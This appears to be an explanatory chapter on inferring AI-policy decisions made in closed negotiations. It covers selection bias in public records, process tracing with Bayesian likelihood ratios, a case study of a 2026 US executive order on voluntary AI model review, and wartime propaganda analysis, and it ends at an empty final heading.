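# Studying AI governance when the important negotiations happen out of public view

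## What does the public record of AI policy leave out?

AI policy is the body of laws, standards, agreements and voluntary promises that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments write some of it, companies write some for themselves, and much of it comes from talks between the two. The bargaining usually takes place in private, so outsiders, including journalists, academics, forecasters, campaigners and many legislators, mostly see only the finished text, such as the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024.

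The public record of a decision is everything about it that an outsider can read at the time, such as laws, official statements, press reports, company filings and published minutes. In AI policy that record is large and grows every week, but it depends on many small choices, such as whether an official took minutes, what a press office announced, and whether someone called a reporter. Selection occurs when some evidence becomes visible and some does not, for reasons linked to its content. Researchers who forget about selection tend to assume that the visible evidence is representative of the whole.

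Negotiators keep these talks closed because it is easier to concede without an audience, and companies do so to protect trade secrets. Critics such as Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, object that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes choices in backroom meetings without political accountability. Their objection is about how policy should be made, while this section covers the narrower problem of what an outsider can find out when the meetings are closed.

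### Where the talks happen

Much of the contact between companies and governments goes through ministerial offices. Vidal (2025) and a colleague, Nasir Muftić, spent more than a year using freedom-of-information laws to ask seven European governments for letters exchanged with large technology companies about AI and any notes of meetings with them. The governments acknowledged many meetings with firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft but released very little about the discussions.

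Legislatures also negotiate in private. When the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, disagree over an EU law, small teams from both usually settle it in a trilogue, a private three-way negotiation with the European Commission. Negotiators reached the deal on the AI Act this way in December 2023, after three days of talks. Outsiders could read each side's opening position beforehand and the agreed text some weeks later, but they could see little of who had traded what. In the United States, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake; they had objected in a letter to Schumer in June 2023.

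The public can see even less of the agreements between AI companies and government testing bodies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test AI models, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The announcement summarised the terms but did not include the agreements themselves. The US framework for reviewing AI models in 2026 is also unpublished, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read it.

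Some talks between rival countries are unofficial dialogues, in which experts and company staff who do not speak for their governments try out ideas that officials cannot yet discuss. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The public learned of the meetings in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported them.

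AI policy has begun to rely directly on company boards, which normally meet in private. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Görgen (2026), a critic of the deal, stresses in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves the audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the reports. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since an outside firm can do an audit and give the result to the board.

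### What, why, and whether

An outsider may want to know what the parties decided, why they decided it, or whether anyone is carrying it out. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be almost no help with the others. The Joint Commitment is a useful example.

The public record shows what the parties decided much more clearly than why. Six companies and a president put their names to a text, and the press described its contents within a day. The companies may have wanted to head off legislation, the White House may have wanted something to show voters, or both sides may simply have thought the controls were a good idea. Any of these motives would have led to roughly the same text. A clause that suits a company is weak evidence that the company asked for it, because officials sometimes want the same thing for their own reasons. Signatories' public explanations are evidence too, but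 they are written for an audience.

Whether outsiders can tell if the companies keep the commitment depends partly on how the deal is designed. If audit reports go only to boards, outsiders couldn't use them to distinguish a company that complied fully from one that never hired an auditor.

### Four filters

Evidence of a decision made in private reaches readers only if people record, keep and release it, and a researcher then selects it. Evidence can be lost at any of these stages, and the losses matter more because they are mostly not random.

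The public record leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. Denmark's digital ministry told Vidal and Muftić that it had met with companies but that nobody had recorded minutes, so no later archive can fill the gap. Lee (2016), in *The Library of Babel Problem*, a paper on how political scientists use archives, considers the initial creation of records the most common and troublesome source of bias. Governments record their own activities far better than the society around them. They also document the cases where their power worked: a colonial government kept detailed notes on the chiefs it taxed and few on those who paid nothing. Formal disputes leave more paper than routine business because they generate submissions and appeals. The record of AI policy therefore probably covers companies that fight a rule through official channels in detail and misses those that settle the matter by phone.

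Written records also have to survive. An Allied air raid on Potsdam in 1945 destroyed the archives of the German army, but staff had already moved certain classes of papers to safety. In the West Bengal State Archives, termites ate much of the early colonial record, and Lee notes that the staff seem to have kept the termites away from files on left-wing activism. Even when records are lost by chance, those that somebody thought important are more likely to survive. A messaging app set to delete conversations after a week probably does comparable damage today, and officials choose which conversations to have on it.

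Most complaints about secrecy concern the release of documents. The answers Vidal and Muftić received show that governments can withhold information on many separate grounds. Spain's economy ministry classed its minutes as internal notes, outside the transparency law. Ireland's enterprise department cited the companies' commercial interests. Britain's business department sent redacted copies without the names of the officials who attended. Britain's science and technology department refused because answering would cost more than the legal limit, and Germany's Federal Chancellery gave similar reasons. Refusals on cost are probably not neutral, because the offices with the most correspondence with technology companies are the most likely to exceed the limit.

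Companies also negotiate over what is made public. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Even a long release may reveal little. In September 2026, a lawsuit over the unpublished US framework produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

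Researchers then select from the record that remains, which can introduce bias. The political scientist Ian Lustick gave the classic warning about this in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996). Social scientists who test theories on history take their facts from historians, whose accounts of the same events differ. Lustick argued that almost nobody had asked how social scientists should choose among those accounts. Left to instinct, they favour the ones that fit the theory they are testing. Cameron Thies's *A Pragmatic Guide to Qualitative Historical Analysis* (2002) advises students of international relations on limiting both their own bias and unwarranted selectivity in their use of sources. Darnton's *Archives and Inference* (2018) builds on both works in a study of documents about America's entry into the Second World War.

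Lee extends the worry about historians' books to archives, which hold too many files for a researcher to read them all. Someone studying India's foreign policy between 1947 and 1955 faces 42,654 files, most of them handwritten. Lee imagines a scholar who believes that colonial rule caused religious conflict, looks up "religion" in the index, and finds plenty of official meddling in religious affairs. The scholar never reads the files in which officials promoted other divisions, or in which religion never came up. Searchable text makes this easier to do by accident. If an analyst searches a batch of ministry emails for one company's name, every result will mention that company. Lee mainly recommends that researchers decide before they start how they will choose what to read, and tell readers the rule they used.

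### A worked example

Suppose a ministry held 1,000 meetings with companies about a planned AI rule, and in 200 of them a company got the ministry to change the draft. If officials were less likely to minute those 200 meetings or keep the minutes, and much less likely to release them, the public record would understate how often companies changed the draft.

| | Meetings that changed the draft | Other meetings |
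|---|---|---|
| Held | 200 | 800 |
| Minuted | 100 | 640 |
| Minutes kept | 50 | 480 |
| Minutes released | 10 | 360 |

An outsider ends up with 370 sets of minutes, covering more than a third of all the meetings. Ten of them, or 2.7%, are from meetings that changed the draft. The companies succeeded one time in five, but an outsider reading these minutes would naturally conclude that they got almost nothing.

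The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The true odds that a meeting changed the draft are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Minutes of such a meeting had a 5% chance of reaching the public (10 out of 200), against 45% for the others (360 out of 800), a ratio of one to nine. The odds in the released sample are the true odds multiplied by that ratio:

1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36

This matches the 10 to 360 in the table. The formula does not include the sample size, so if the ministry had held twice as many meetings of each kind and treated the minutes the same way, the outsider would have 740 documents and the same wrong answer, held with more confidence. A random sample of only 50 meetings would give a far better estimate. About 95% of such samples would give a share between 10% and 30%.

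An outsider can correct for this only by knowing the ratio, which the released documents do not contain. Knowing the total number of meetings, perhaps from officials' diaries, helps somewhat. The true share of meetings that changed the draft could then be anywhere from 1%, if all 630 meetings without public minutes were routine, to 64%, if they all changed it. That range is too wide to be of much use, and narrowing it takes some knowledge of why the minutes are missing.

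Now suppose an angry official leaks 50 sets of minutes, 40 from meetings that changed the draft and 10 from meetings that did not. A reporter working from the leak would conclude that companies got their way 80% of the time. Researchers often recommend triangulation in such cases, which means checking a claim against independent sources. (Three news stories based on the same briefing count as one source.) The leak and the official release are independent, but averaging them gives about 41%, roughly double the true rate. Triangulation is still useful because such a wide gap between the sources is a warning that at least one was heavily filtered, although it doesn't show which one or how to correct for the filtering.

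The figure can vary widely depending on how the researcher selects documents. Someone with time to read only 40 of the 370 released documents might search for the word "amended" and find all ten important ones along with thirty others. That gives 25%, which is close to the truth only by luck.

### Invisible work and who gets the credit

There are few estimates of how much policy work stays out of sight. One comes from Charbel-Raphael (2026), a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which advises ministerial staff in Paris and takes part in international forums. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael says that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters each written for a single policymaker. CeSIA's website is a showcase and gives little idea of its daily work. Charbel-Raphael predicts that "maybe 90%" of policy work inside administrations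 is largely invisible.

Neither figure is a measurement. The 70% has no unit, such as hours or documents, and the 90% is openly a guess. The post also argues that funders undervalue invisible work, so its author has a reason to think the share is high. The looser claim, that most contact between advisers and officials leaves no public trace, is easier to accept, because Vidal and Muftić ran into the same problem when they asked for the paperwork as outsiders. The post suggests that one cause is how few people in an executive branch matter on a given question. There are perhaps three or four, they all know each other, and an adviser who embarrasses one of them may lose access to the rest.

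A commenter who works in the same French policy circles thought it unlikely that CeSIA's actions had produced the wins that the post seemed to credit partly to it, and wrote that credit for this kind of work is very hard to measure. According to a second comment, invisible work doesn't get corrected because nobody criticises it, nobody sees it fail, and nobody's reputation suffers, so a clumsy intervention could spoil a channel for every other group without anyone finding out why.

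Charbel-Raphael conceded part of this. The post had presented its list of outcomes as open questions and had already acknowledged that public pressure from outsiders might have created the openings insiders used. After the exchange, its author added a note that CeSIA had not been in the vast majority of the rooms in question. The reply limited CeSIA's concrete claims to four things that outsiders can check now or will be able to check soon: certain amendments to the Hiroshima process (a G7 scheme under which AI companies answer a published list of questions), a section of a UNESCO draft on "red lines" (limits that AI should never cross), an online video, and an opinion poll.

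Anyone can confirm that the poll and the video exist, and anyone can read the Hiroshima questions, including one on whistleblower protection that CeSIA says it made sure to add. But the wording of a question does not show whether it would have been there without CeSIA. The post reports a version of this objection from Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI. CeSIA counts how often official documents adopt its recommendations, but Alfour argues that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show only that the adviser has learned what they want to hear. This is hard to dismiss because the post advises newcomers to find out what an official is working on that month and supply something useful for it. The sceptical commenter, who writes "From where I sit", is also relying on private observations that outsiders cannot check.

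## How can a hidden decision be inferred from the traces it leaves?

The wording of the Hiroshima question on whistleblower protection is not enough to tell whether it was included because of CeSIA's advice. An official draft that contained the question before CeSIA raised it would be much better evidence, because we would expect to find such a draft only if officials had wanted the question anyway.

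Political scientists use process tracing to test explanations of a single case by checking for the traces that each would leave along the way. Bennett and Checkel (2014), who edited a collection of essays on the method, recommend it for theories about causal mechanisms, the steps by which a cause produces its effect. It suits closed negotiations because it needs only one case, and talks such as those on the AI Act can't be repeated to compare the results.

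### Listing the rivals

A researcher lists the plausible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, looks for those traces, and adjusts confidence in each explanation according to what turned up. Most of the difficulty lies in the first two steps. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn against testing a favoured explanation against the mere claim that it is false. Suppose police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If the only other plausible killer is a bitter ex-spouse who can still get at A's belongings and wants to frame A, the glove proves little. If the only other candidate is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A. "A didn't do it" covers both possibilities, so it doesn't determine how surprising the glove would be.

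Their main example comes from Fairfield's research on Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich in 2005. Fairfield attributes this to an "equity appeal". Inequality had become prominent in that year's presidential race, the right's candidate blamed the government for it, and the president replied by challenging the right to help abolish the subsidy. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another is that the right's wealthy supporters had less money in the affected assets by then and no longer cared much.

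For each piece of evidence, Fairfield and Charman ask how surprising it would be if a given explanation were true. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had discussed abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea every time because the right resisted. Those refusals would be very odd if the party system produced consensus, since the system had not changed in the meantime. Fairfield and Charman judge the testimony about a thousand times more likely if the equity appeal explains the right's eventual consent than if the party system does. They judge it only twice as likely under the equity appeal as under the explanation about wealthy supporters, because a slow decline in assets would also produce years of refusal followed by consent.

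Fairfield and Charman treat testimony as evidence that a certain person made a certain statement, and leave open whether the statement is true. Chile's former president told Fairfield that the subsidy would never have ended without the challenge to the right's candidate. The president had some reason to say this even if it was false, because it made the government look good. But Fairfield and Charman thought their informants sincere and well informed, and settled on a ratio of ten to one.

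### Four tests and a formula

The best-known way of grading evidence in process tracing uses four non-numerical tests. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named them in a 1997 handbook for students, and researchers still use his names.

A straw in the wind is a trace that is slightly more likely if the explanation is true, so finding it or missing it changes little. A hoop test looks for a trace that the explanation practically requires. If a company dictated a clause, for example, someone from the company must have been in touch with the drafters. Failing a hoop test seriously weakens an explanation, but many false explanations pass. A smoking gun is a trace that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which the company supplies the clause word for word. Its absence means little, since the company could have dictated the wording by phone. A doubly decisive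 test looks for a trace that the explanation practically requires and that would hardly exist otherwise, but researchers rarely find one.

Each test depends on the chance of finding the trace if the explanation is true and the chance of finding it if a rival is true. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the search fails, the ratio uses the chances of not finding the trace instead. The table uses invented figures and starts every explanation at 50%.

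| Test | Chance of trace if true | Chance if rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 | 99% | 5% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds:

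odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Finding the smoking gun turns that into 20 to 1, or about 95%.

A researcher with several pieces of evidence multiplies by the ratio for each in turn, but has to calculate each ratio as if the earlier evidence were already known. Fairfield and Charman imagine an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant may have read the newspaper, in which case the informant's account adds little to the evidence the newspaper already provided.

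Fairfield and Charman would drop Van Evera's names because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the trace has a 20% chance of appearing if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The trace is only 4 times as likely if the explanation is true, so finding it would raise a 50% chance that the explanation is true to 80%. They prefer to express these ratios in decibels, the scale used for loudness, where a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The old names are probably still useful for planning a search, since they separate traces whose absence would count heavily against an explanation from those whose presence would nearly prove it.

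### When nothing turns up

Outsiders to AI policy mostly find nothing: no leak, no minutes, no filing. The same rule applies to silence. Suppose that a secret event, say an undisclosed side agreement between a company and a ministry, has a prior probability P, meaning its probability before anyone looks for evidence. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that an outsider would by now have seen evidence of the event if it had happened. If the event happened, the chance of silence is 1 − d. If it did not happen, silence is certain, assuming that nobody fabricates evidence. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 1 − d, and the probability that the event happened, after silence, is

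P(1 − d) / (1 − Pd)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a side agreement exists (P = 0.3), looks for traces of it and finds none. Let d be the chance that the outsider would have found a trace if the agreement existed. If d is 0.9, the probability of an agreement falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, and the outsider can mostly stop worrying about it. If d is 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%. Competent concealment pushes d towards zero, which leaves the probability close to the outsider's initial estimate. Estimating d is a separate and harder problem.

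Under these assumptions, silence can never make the event more likely, because 1 − d is never more than one. People who argue that the lack of evidence shows how good the cover-up was are therefore mistaken. If they think the parties would have hidden everything, they may keep their original suspicion, but the silence is no reason to raise it.

A missing record is evidence of a hidden decision when innocent events leave records more often. The imaginary ministry that held 1,000 meetings with companies released no minutes for 190 of the 200 meetings that changed its draft rule, and none for 440 of the other 800. Minutes are therefore 1.7 times as likely to be missing for a meeting that changed the draft (95% against 55%). An outsider who knows that a meeting took place and finds its minutes missing should raise the probability that it changed the draft from 20% to about 30%.

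What missing evidence means depends on whether the people involved had a reason to leave any. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to work out how the actors in their theory decide whether to leave evidence of what they did and why. If the theory's assumptions give those actors a motive to leave nothing, a lack of evidence does not count against it. A theory that a company privately threatened to move its laboratory abroad can therefore survive a lack of evidence, but a theory that a minister stood up to the company to win votes cannot, because the minister would have wanted voters to know.

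Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest testing a mechanism indirectly, with evidence from outside the case about whether such actors think and behave as the theory assumes. If emails from an unrelated lawsuit showed that a firm habitually sends ministries its own draft clauses, a researcher could reasonably think it more likely that the firm did so this time, though the emails would fall well short of proving it. They recommend specifying the status of each step in the causal chain, which can make up for gaps in the evidence. A missing record matters less for a step that could have happened in several ways than for one on which the whole explanation depends.

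Disagreement that is hidden when a decision is made sometimes becomes visible later. Evangelista (2014), in *Explaining the Cold War's end*, studied Mikhail Gorbachev's December 1988 speech at the United Nations, in which he announced a cut of half a million Soviet troops and declared that Eastern Europe should have "freedom of choice". Resistance within the Soviet leadership was barely visible at the time, so scholars could treat that leadership as a single actor. It emerged when officials had to carry out the policy, and it led to the foreign minister's resignation and an attempted coup. Evangelista recommends tracing a process from well before an event to well after it. In July 1986, Gorbachev had already told Politburo colleagues that the methods used in Hungary and Czechoslovakia would no longer work, which makes it hard to dismiss the speech as a gesture for a foreign audience.

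### Why the US executive order shrank

The 2026 US order on AI is a good test case because a draft and the signed text are public, while the discussions between them are not. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an order on AI and cybersecurity, and technology executives were due to join President Trump for the signing on 21 May. Trump cancelled the signing that day, then signed a revised order privately on 2 June.

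Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft order. Under the draft, federal agencies would have designed a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One clause ruled out any reading of the section that would create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, quote the corresponding passages from the signed order, which keeps the licensing clause unchanged but shortens the 90 days to 30.

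Press accounts differ on what the draft would have required. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and that the final version softened its reporting requirements for companies. In the published draft, however, review is voluntary and there are no such reporting requirements. There may have been a tougher version earlier, and The Next Web may have heard about it from somebody who had seen it. But its account implies a retreat from compulsory to optional review, while the published draft and final order show a shorter review window in a scheme that was voluntary in both.

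Three explanations are worth testing. The lobbying explanation is that Trump would have signed the 90-day text if nobody had brought him the industry's objections. The president's-worry explanation is that he would have cut the window anyway because he feared losing ground to China. The agency explanation is that officials disagreed about the review and compromised on 30 days. Gizmodo also relays a Politico report that the chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent lower-level colleagues. That might explain a postponement, but it fails a hoop test as an explanation of the shorter window, because after a scheduling conflict the same text would have come back on another day.

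The most useful evidence is another Politico report, which describes David Sacks taking the industry's concerns directly to Trump the night before the planned signing. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. The lobbying explanation predicts a visit like this, but it could also have happened if Trump had already made up his mind. How much the visit supports the agency explanation depends on Sacks's job at the time. Gizmodo calls Sacks the administration's AI czar, but Burg and Worcester report that he had stepped down in March. A former official who passes on companies' complaints looks more like a lobbyist than one side of a dispute inside the government.

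Trump told reporters the next morning, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and added that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. He would say this if the worry was his own, but he would probably also say it if Sacks had persuaded him the night before, and no president is likely to announce that companies asked for the change.

Details of the final text are also evidence. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, proposes treating detailed features of an outcome as observable consequences of its supposed cause. If agencies had fought over the order, their roles might have changed between the draft and the signed version. But the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities involves the same four offices in the draft and in The Next Web's account of the signed order: the Treasury,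 the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The shorter window addresses Sacks's complaint about speed but not the fear that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. If that argument had fully prevailed, there might have been no review at all, but Trump was also under pressure from the other side. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign.

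None of the three press accounts quotes a company asking for a shorter window. Even if a company had asked, the chance of this being reported within two weeks is low, perhaps 20%, so the lack of a quote is only slight evidence against lobbying. Companies might also have asked without affecting the decision, so the probability of finding no such quote under the other explanations is set at 0.9 rather than 1.

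The probabilities below are rough, illustrative judgements of how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Company lobbying | President's own worry | Disagreement among agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico's report about Sacks | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trump's remark, given that report | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
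| Shorter window, other known terms the same | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No company on record asking for it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.018 |
| Probability, from equal starting chances | 56% | 36% | 8% |

Lobbying is about 1.6 times as probable as the president's own worry, a lead of 2 decibels. That is less than the roughly 3 decibels that Fairfield and Charman give as the smallest noticeable change in loudness. The lead also depends on one anonymous report. Without it, and with the probability of Trump's remark under lobbying cut to 0.6 because nobody would then have primed him, lobbying falls to about a third and the president's worry rises to about half. If Sacks was still a serving official, the 0.2 in the first row might be 0.5, and disagreement among agencies would double to 17%.

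Two other pieces of evidence look stronger than they are. Sacks praised the signed order for expressly forbidding a licensing regime, but that clause was already in the draft Trump refused to sign, so the praise is weak evidence that lobbying changed the order. The Next Web called Silicon Valley's objections "decisive" and described a victory for a pro-industry faction in the White House, but it named no source for either judgement. Its account of the draft also doesn't match the published draft, so a likelihood ratio close to 1 seems right.

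The exercise suggests which documents to look for next. A company letter dated before 2 June that mentions 30 days would be nearly conclusive evidence of lobbying. A staff draft written before Sacks's visit that includes a 30-day window would strongly favour the agency explanation.

### The dispute over numbers

Scholars disagree about whether to attach numbers to process tracing. In 2015, Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a formal model that combines statistical data on many cases with clues from within individual cases. It sorts cases by how they would respond to a cause, for instance whether the outcome would have happened without it. Fairfield and Charman think this model is more complex than a researcher needs to explain a single event. They would directly assess how likely the evidence would be under each explanation, but they also want to make the reasoning explicit.

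They make a fairly modest case for using numbers. They concede that nobody in social science can derive such probabilities unambiguously, and that precise figures may just disguise vague judgements. Their worked appendix on the Chilean reform ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. In their teaching experience, a day or two of workshops is not enough, and students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. They expect the least benefit where the evidence is overwhelming or very weak. Where the evidence is mixed, they warn that small changes in the numbers can reverse the result, as happens with the executive order. They think the method is most valuable when scholars disagree, because it shows whether the disagreement is about starting assumptions or one particular piece of evidence.

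Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concludes that the method in its current state introduces more bias than it corrects. Zaks also doubts that rival explanations in social science often exclude one another, although the arithmetic assumes they do. Evangelista's chapter supports this doubt. Evangelista groups theories of the Cold War's end into four families but acknowledges that they overlap considerably, since few people would deny that Soviet economic decline played some part.

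Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* that critics have confused causes with hypotheses. Two causes can operate together, but at most one of the hypotheses "only the first", "only the second" and "both, in this particular way" can be true. This answers the logical objection but not the practical one. A researcher still has to decide how many combinations to write down, and Zaks complains that the literature gives conflicting advice on how to build them.

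In a later reply, Zaks tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. A witness thought Adam's car had been near the scene, while card receipts put Bertrand at an out-of-town restaurant. Bertrand had also left a voice mail asking the victim to drop off paperwork near where the body was found. Starting from equal chances and what seemed cautious probabilities, Zaks calculated a 92% probability that Bertrand had lured the victim and Adam had committed the murder. No evidence linked the suspects to each other or directly linked either one to the crime.

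That result is alarming, but the arithmetic shows where it comes from. Zaks gave the car and the receipts the same probabilities whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so only the voice mail separates those two theories, by a ratio of 12 to 1. Equal starting chances also gave a conspiracy one chance in three before anyone looked at the evidence. If it starts at one in twenty, with the rest split evenly between the suspects, its final probability drops from 92% to about 56%. A reader can find both weak points in a minute, which would be harder if the reasoning were spread over several pages of prose. Fairfield and Charman claim roughly this benefit, but it depends on readers who check, and Zaks notes that most reviewers of applied work are experts in the subject and not in the method.

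The executive order case has the same weakness. Sacks reportedly warned Trump about China on Wednesday night, and Trump talked about China on Thursday morning. If that warning caused his concern, then lobbying and the president's worry about competitiveness are two steps in the same process. Under the definitions used here, that counts as lobbying, because Trump would otherwise have signed. Someone who asked only what was on the president's mind when he refused to sign would attribute the decision to his own worry, and so reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

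## Can official statements show what their authors are hiding?

Trump's remark about leading China did little to explain why the executive order shrank, but some official statements reveal more than their authors intend. The Second World War provided an unusually good test of reading such statements for hidden plans. American analysts inferred German intentions from German broadcasts during the war, and a researcher later checked their inferences against captured German records.

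The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American radio, began monitoring foreign stations in 1941, partly because a State Department official feared that war would close American embassies and end their reporting. Mercado (2001), in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, describes the monitoring unit's first analytical report, dated 6 December 1941. In it, analysts noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The report gave no date or target, but it shows the basic technique of comparing a station's broadcasts with its earlier ones and noticing what is missing.

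From January 1943 the unit's German section wrote a weekly report on Nazi propaganda. It drew on transcripts of Germany's international broadcasts and summaries of its domestic programmes, which a bureau in London monitored in partnership with the BBC. Having both was useful because a government may tell its own people things it does not tell foreigners.

### What George checked

Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the results in a 1956 article and a 1959 book, *Propaganda Analysis*. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review from the agency's files, describes how George reconstructed the reasoning behind the analysts' inferences and compared their conclusions with German war documents and information from German officials. Twenty case studies cover questions such as whether Germany would attack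 in Russia in 1943 and where its leaders expected an Allied landing in 1942.

The 81% success rate that later writers usually quote covers only the inferences that George could score. George (1956) explains in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* that he selected cases where historical materials allowed some verification, which leaves out any inference that the surviving German evidence did not address. One of his main checks was the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. According to Doob's *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, the pages that American authorities salvaged in Berlin run from January 1942 to December 1943, with many gaps.

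The unscored inferences could matter a lot. If George had been able to score only half of all the inferences, the success rate for the whole set could be anywhere from about 40% to about 90%. The 81% should also be compared with a baseline, because an analyst who predicts every week that Germany will not launch a new offensive will be right most weeks. On evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, with mistakes equally common in both directions, 81% accuracy amounts to a likelihood ratio of slightly more than 4, so one such inference is useful evidence but not conclusive.

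The forecast for the eastern front in 1943 is more impressive because other people got it wrong. Germany had launched huge offensives in Russia in the two previous summers. In late May 1943 a senior American general returned from conferences in Washington with the appraisal that Germany was about to attack again on a "monstrous" scale, to knock Russia out of the war. Hitler's order of 13 March had called only for taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels wrote in his diary on 7 May that a limited offensive towards Kursk was coming. Hitler launched it on 5 July. The battle was enormous, but the plan was much narrower than those of 1941 and 1942, and Germany attempted nothing comparable that year.

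Other inferences were harder to judge. In 1942 the analysts noticed a change in German broadcasts to Brazil. George found no document linking the change to a military plan, but he did find that a memorandum on opening hostilities against Brazil was discussed at a conference with Hitler on 14 May, and that Hitler authorised a strong submarine attack for early August. German submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August. The records show that Germany had a plan, but not that the broadcasters knew about it.

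### Reasoning backwards from a broadcast

George describes a method in which the analyst asks what the propagandist is trying to achieve with a particular message, and then what the leaders must expect or intend for that aim to make sense. He compares this to how historians judge causes, by imagining how things would have gone if one condition had been different. Early analysts had hoped for a more direct method, based on one regular link between propaganda and action, such as a theme that always appeared before an invasion.

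In 1943 Japan was executing some of the Allied airmen it shot down, and one inference was about whether Germany would do the same. Goebbels's diary for 10 May records that Hitler did not intend to copy the Japanese. Goebbels wrote that the German press could mention Japan's strong language but must not suggest to the public that Germany should follow. An analyst who saw German newspapers report Japan's threats without recommending the same for Germany could infer Hitler's decision.

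The best-known case concerns the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany fired at Britain from June 1944. German radio had long been promising retaliation for Allied bombing. Goebbels threatened a "terrible reply", and Time's *The Enemy* reported that the British public, used to stories of secret weapons, smiled at the news. Even after the Allies found launching sites in northern France, the missiles took so long to arrive that some highly placed officers suggested the sites were a hoax to draw bombers away from better targets.

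British propaganda analysts assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in Germany's power, because he depended on their trust and a promised weapon that never came would damage it. They concluded that Germany had some kind of new weapon. The theory that the weapon was a hoax meant for Allied bombers also would not explain why Goebbels was raising hopes at home.

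The analysts then tried to date the attack. If broken promises were damaging, Goebbels would not start promising retaliation too long before Germany could deliver it. They assumed he would risk doing so at most about three months ahead. They combined that limit with small shifts in the propaganda, which they took as signs of what the leaders privately expected, and estimated that the attack would come in the early months of 1944.

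The first flying bombs came in June, so the estimate was months too early as a forecast of the attack. But the analysts had estimated when German leaders expected to be ready, and Allied bombers were disrupting the preparations. George found partial support in Goebbels's diary for September 1943, which records Hitler saying that air raids on the research station at Peenemünde and on launching sites had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks. An official statement can at best show what its author believed at the time, and he may be wrong about his own timetable.

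The British also had a scientific intelligence report on German long-range rockets, dated 26 June 1943, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in *Miracle Weapons* (1943). The propaganda analysts were therefore interpreting threats about a weapon that other branches of intelligence already suspected. This makes their deduction less remarkable, but the method probably works best when analysts have other evidence too.

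### What the Americans missed

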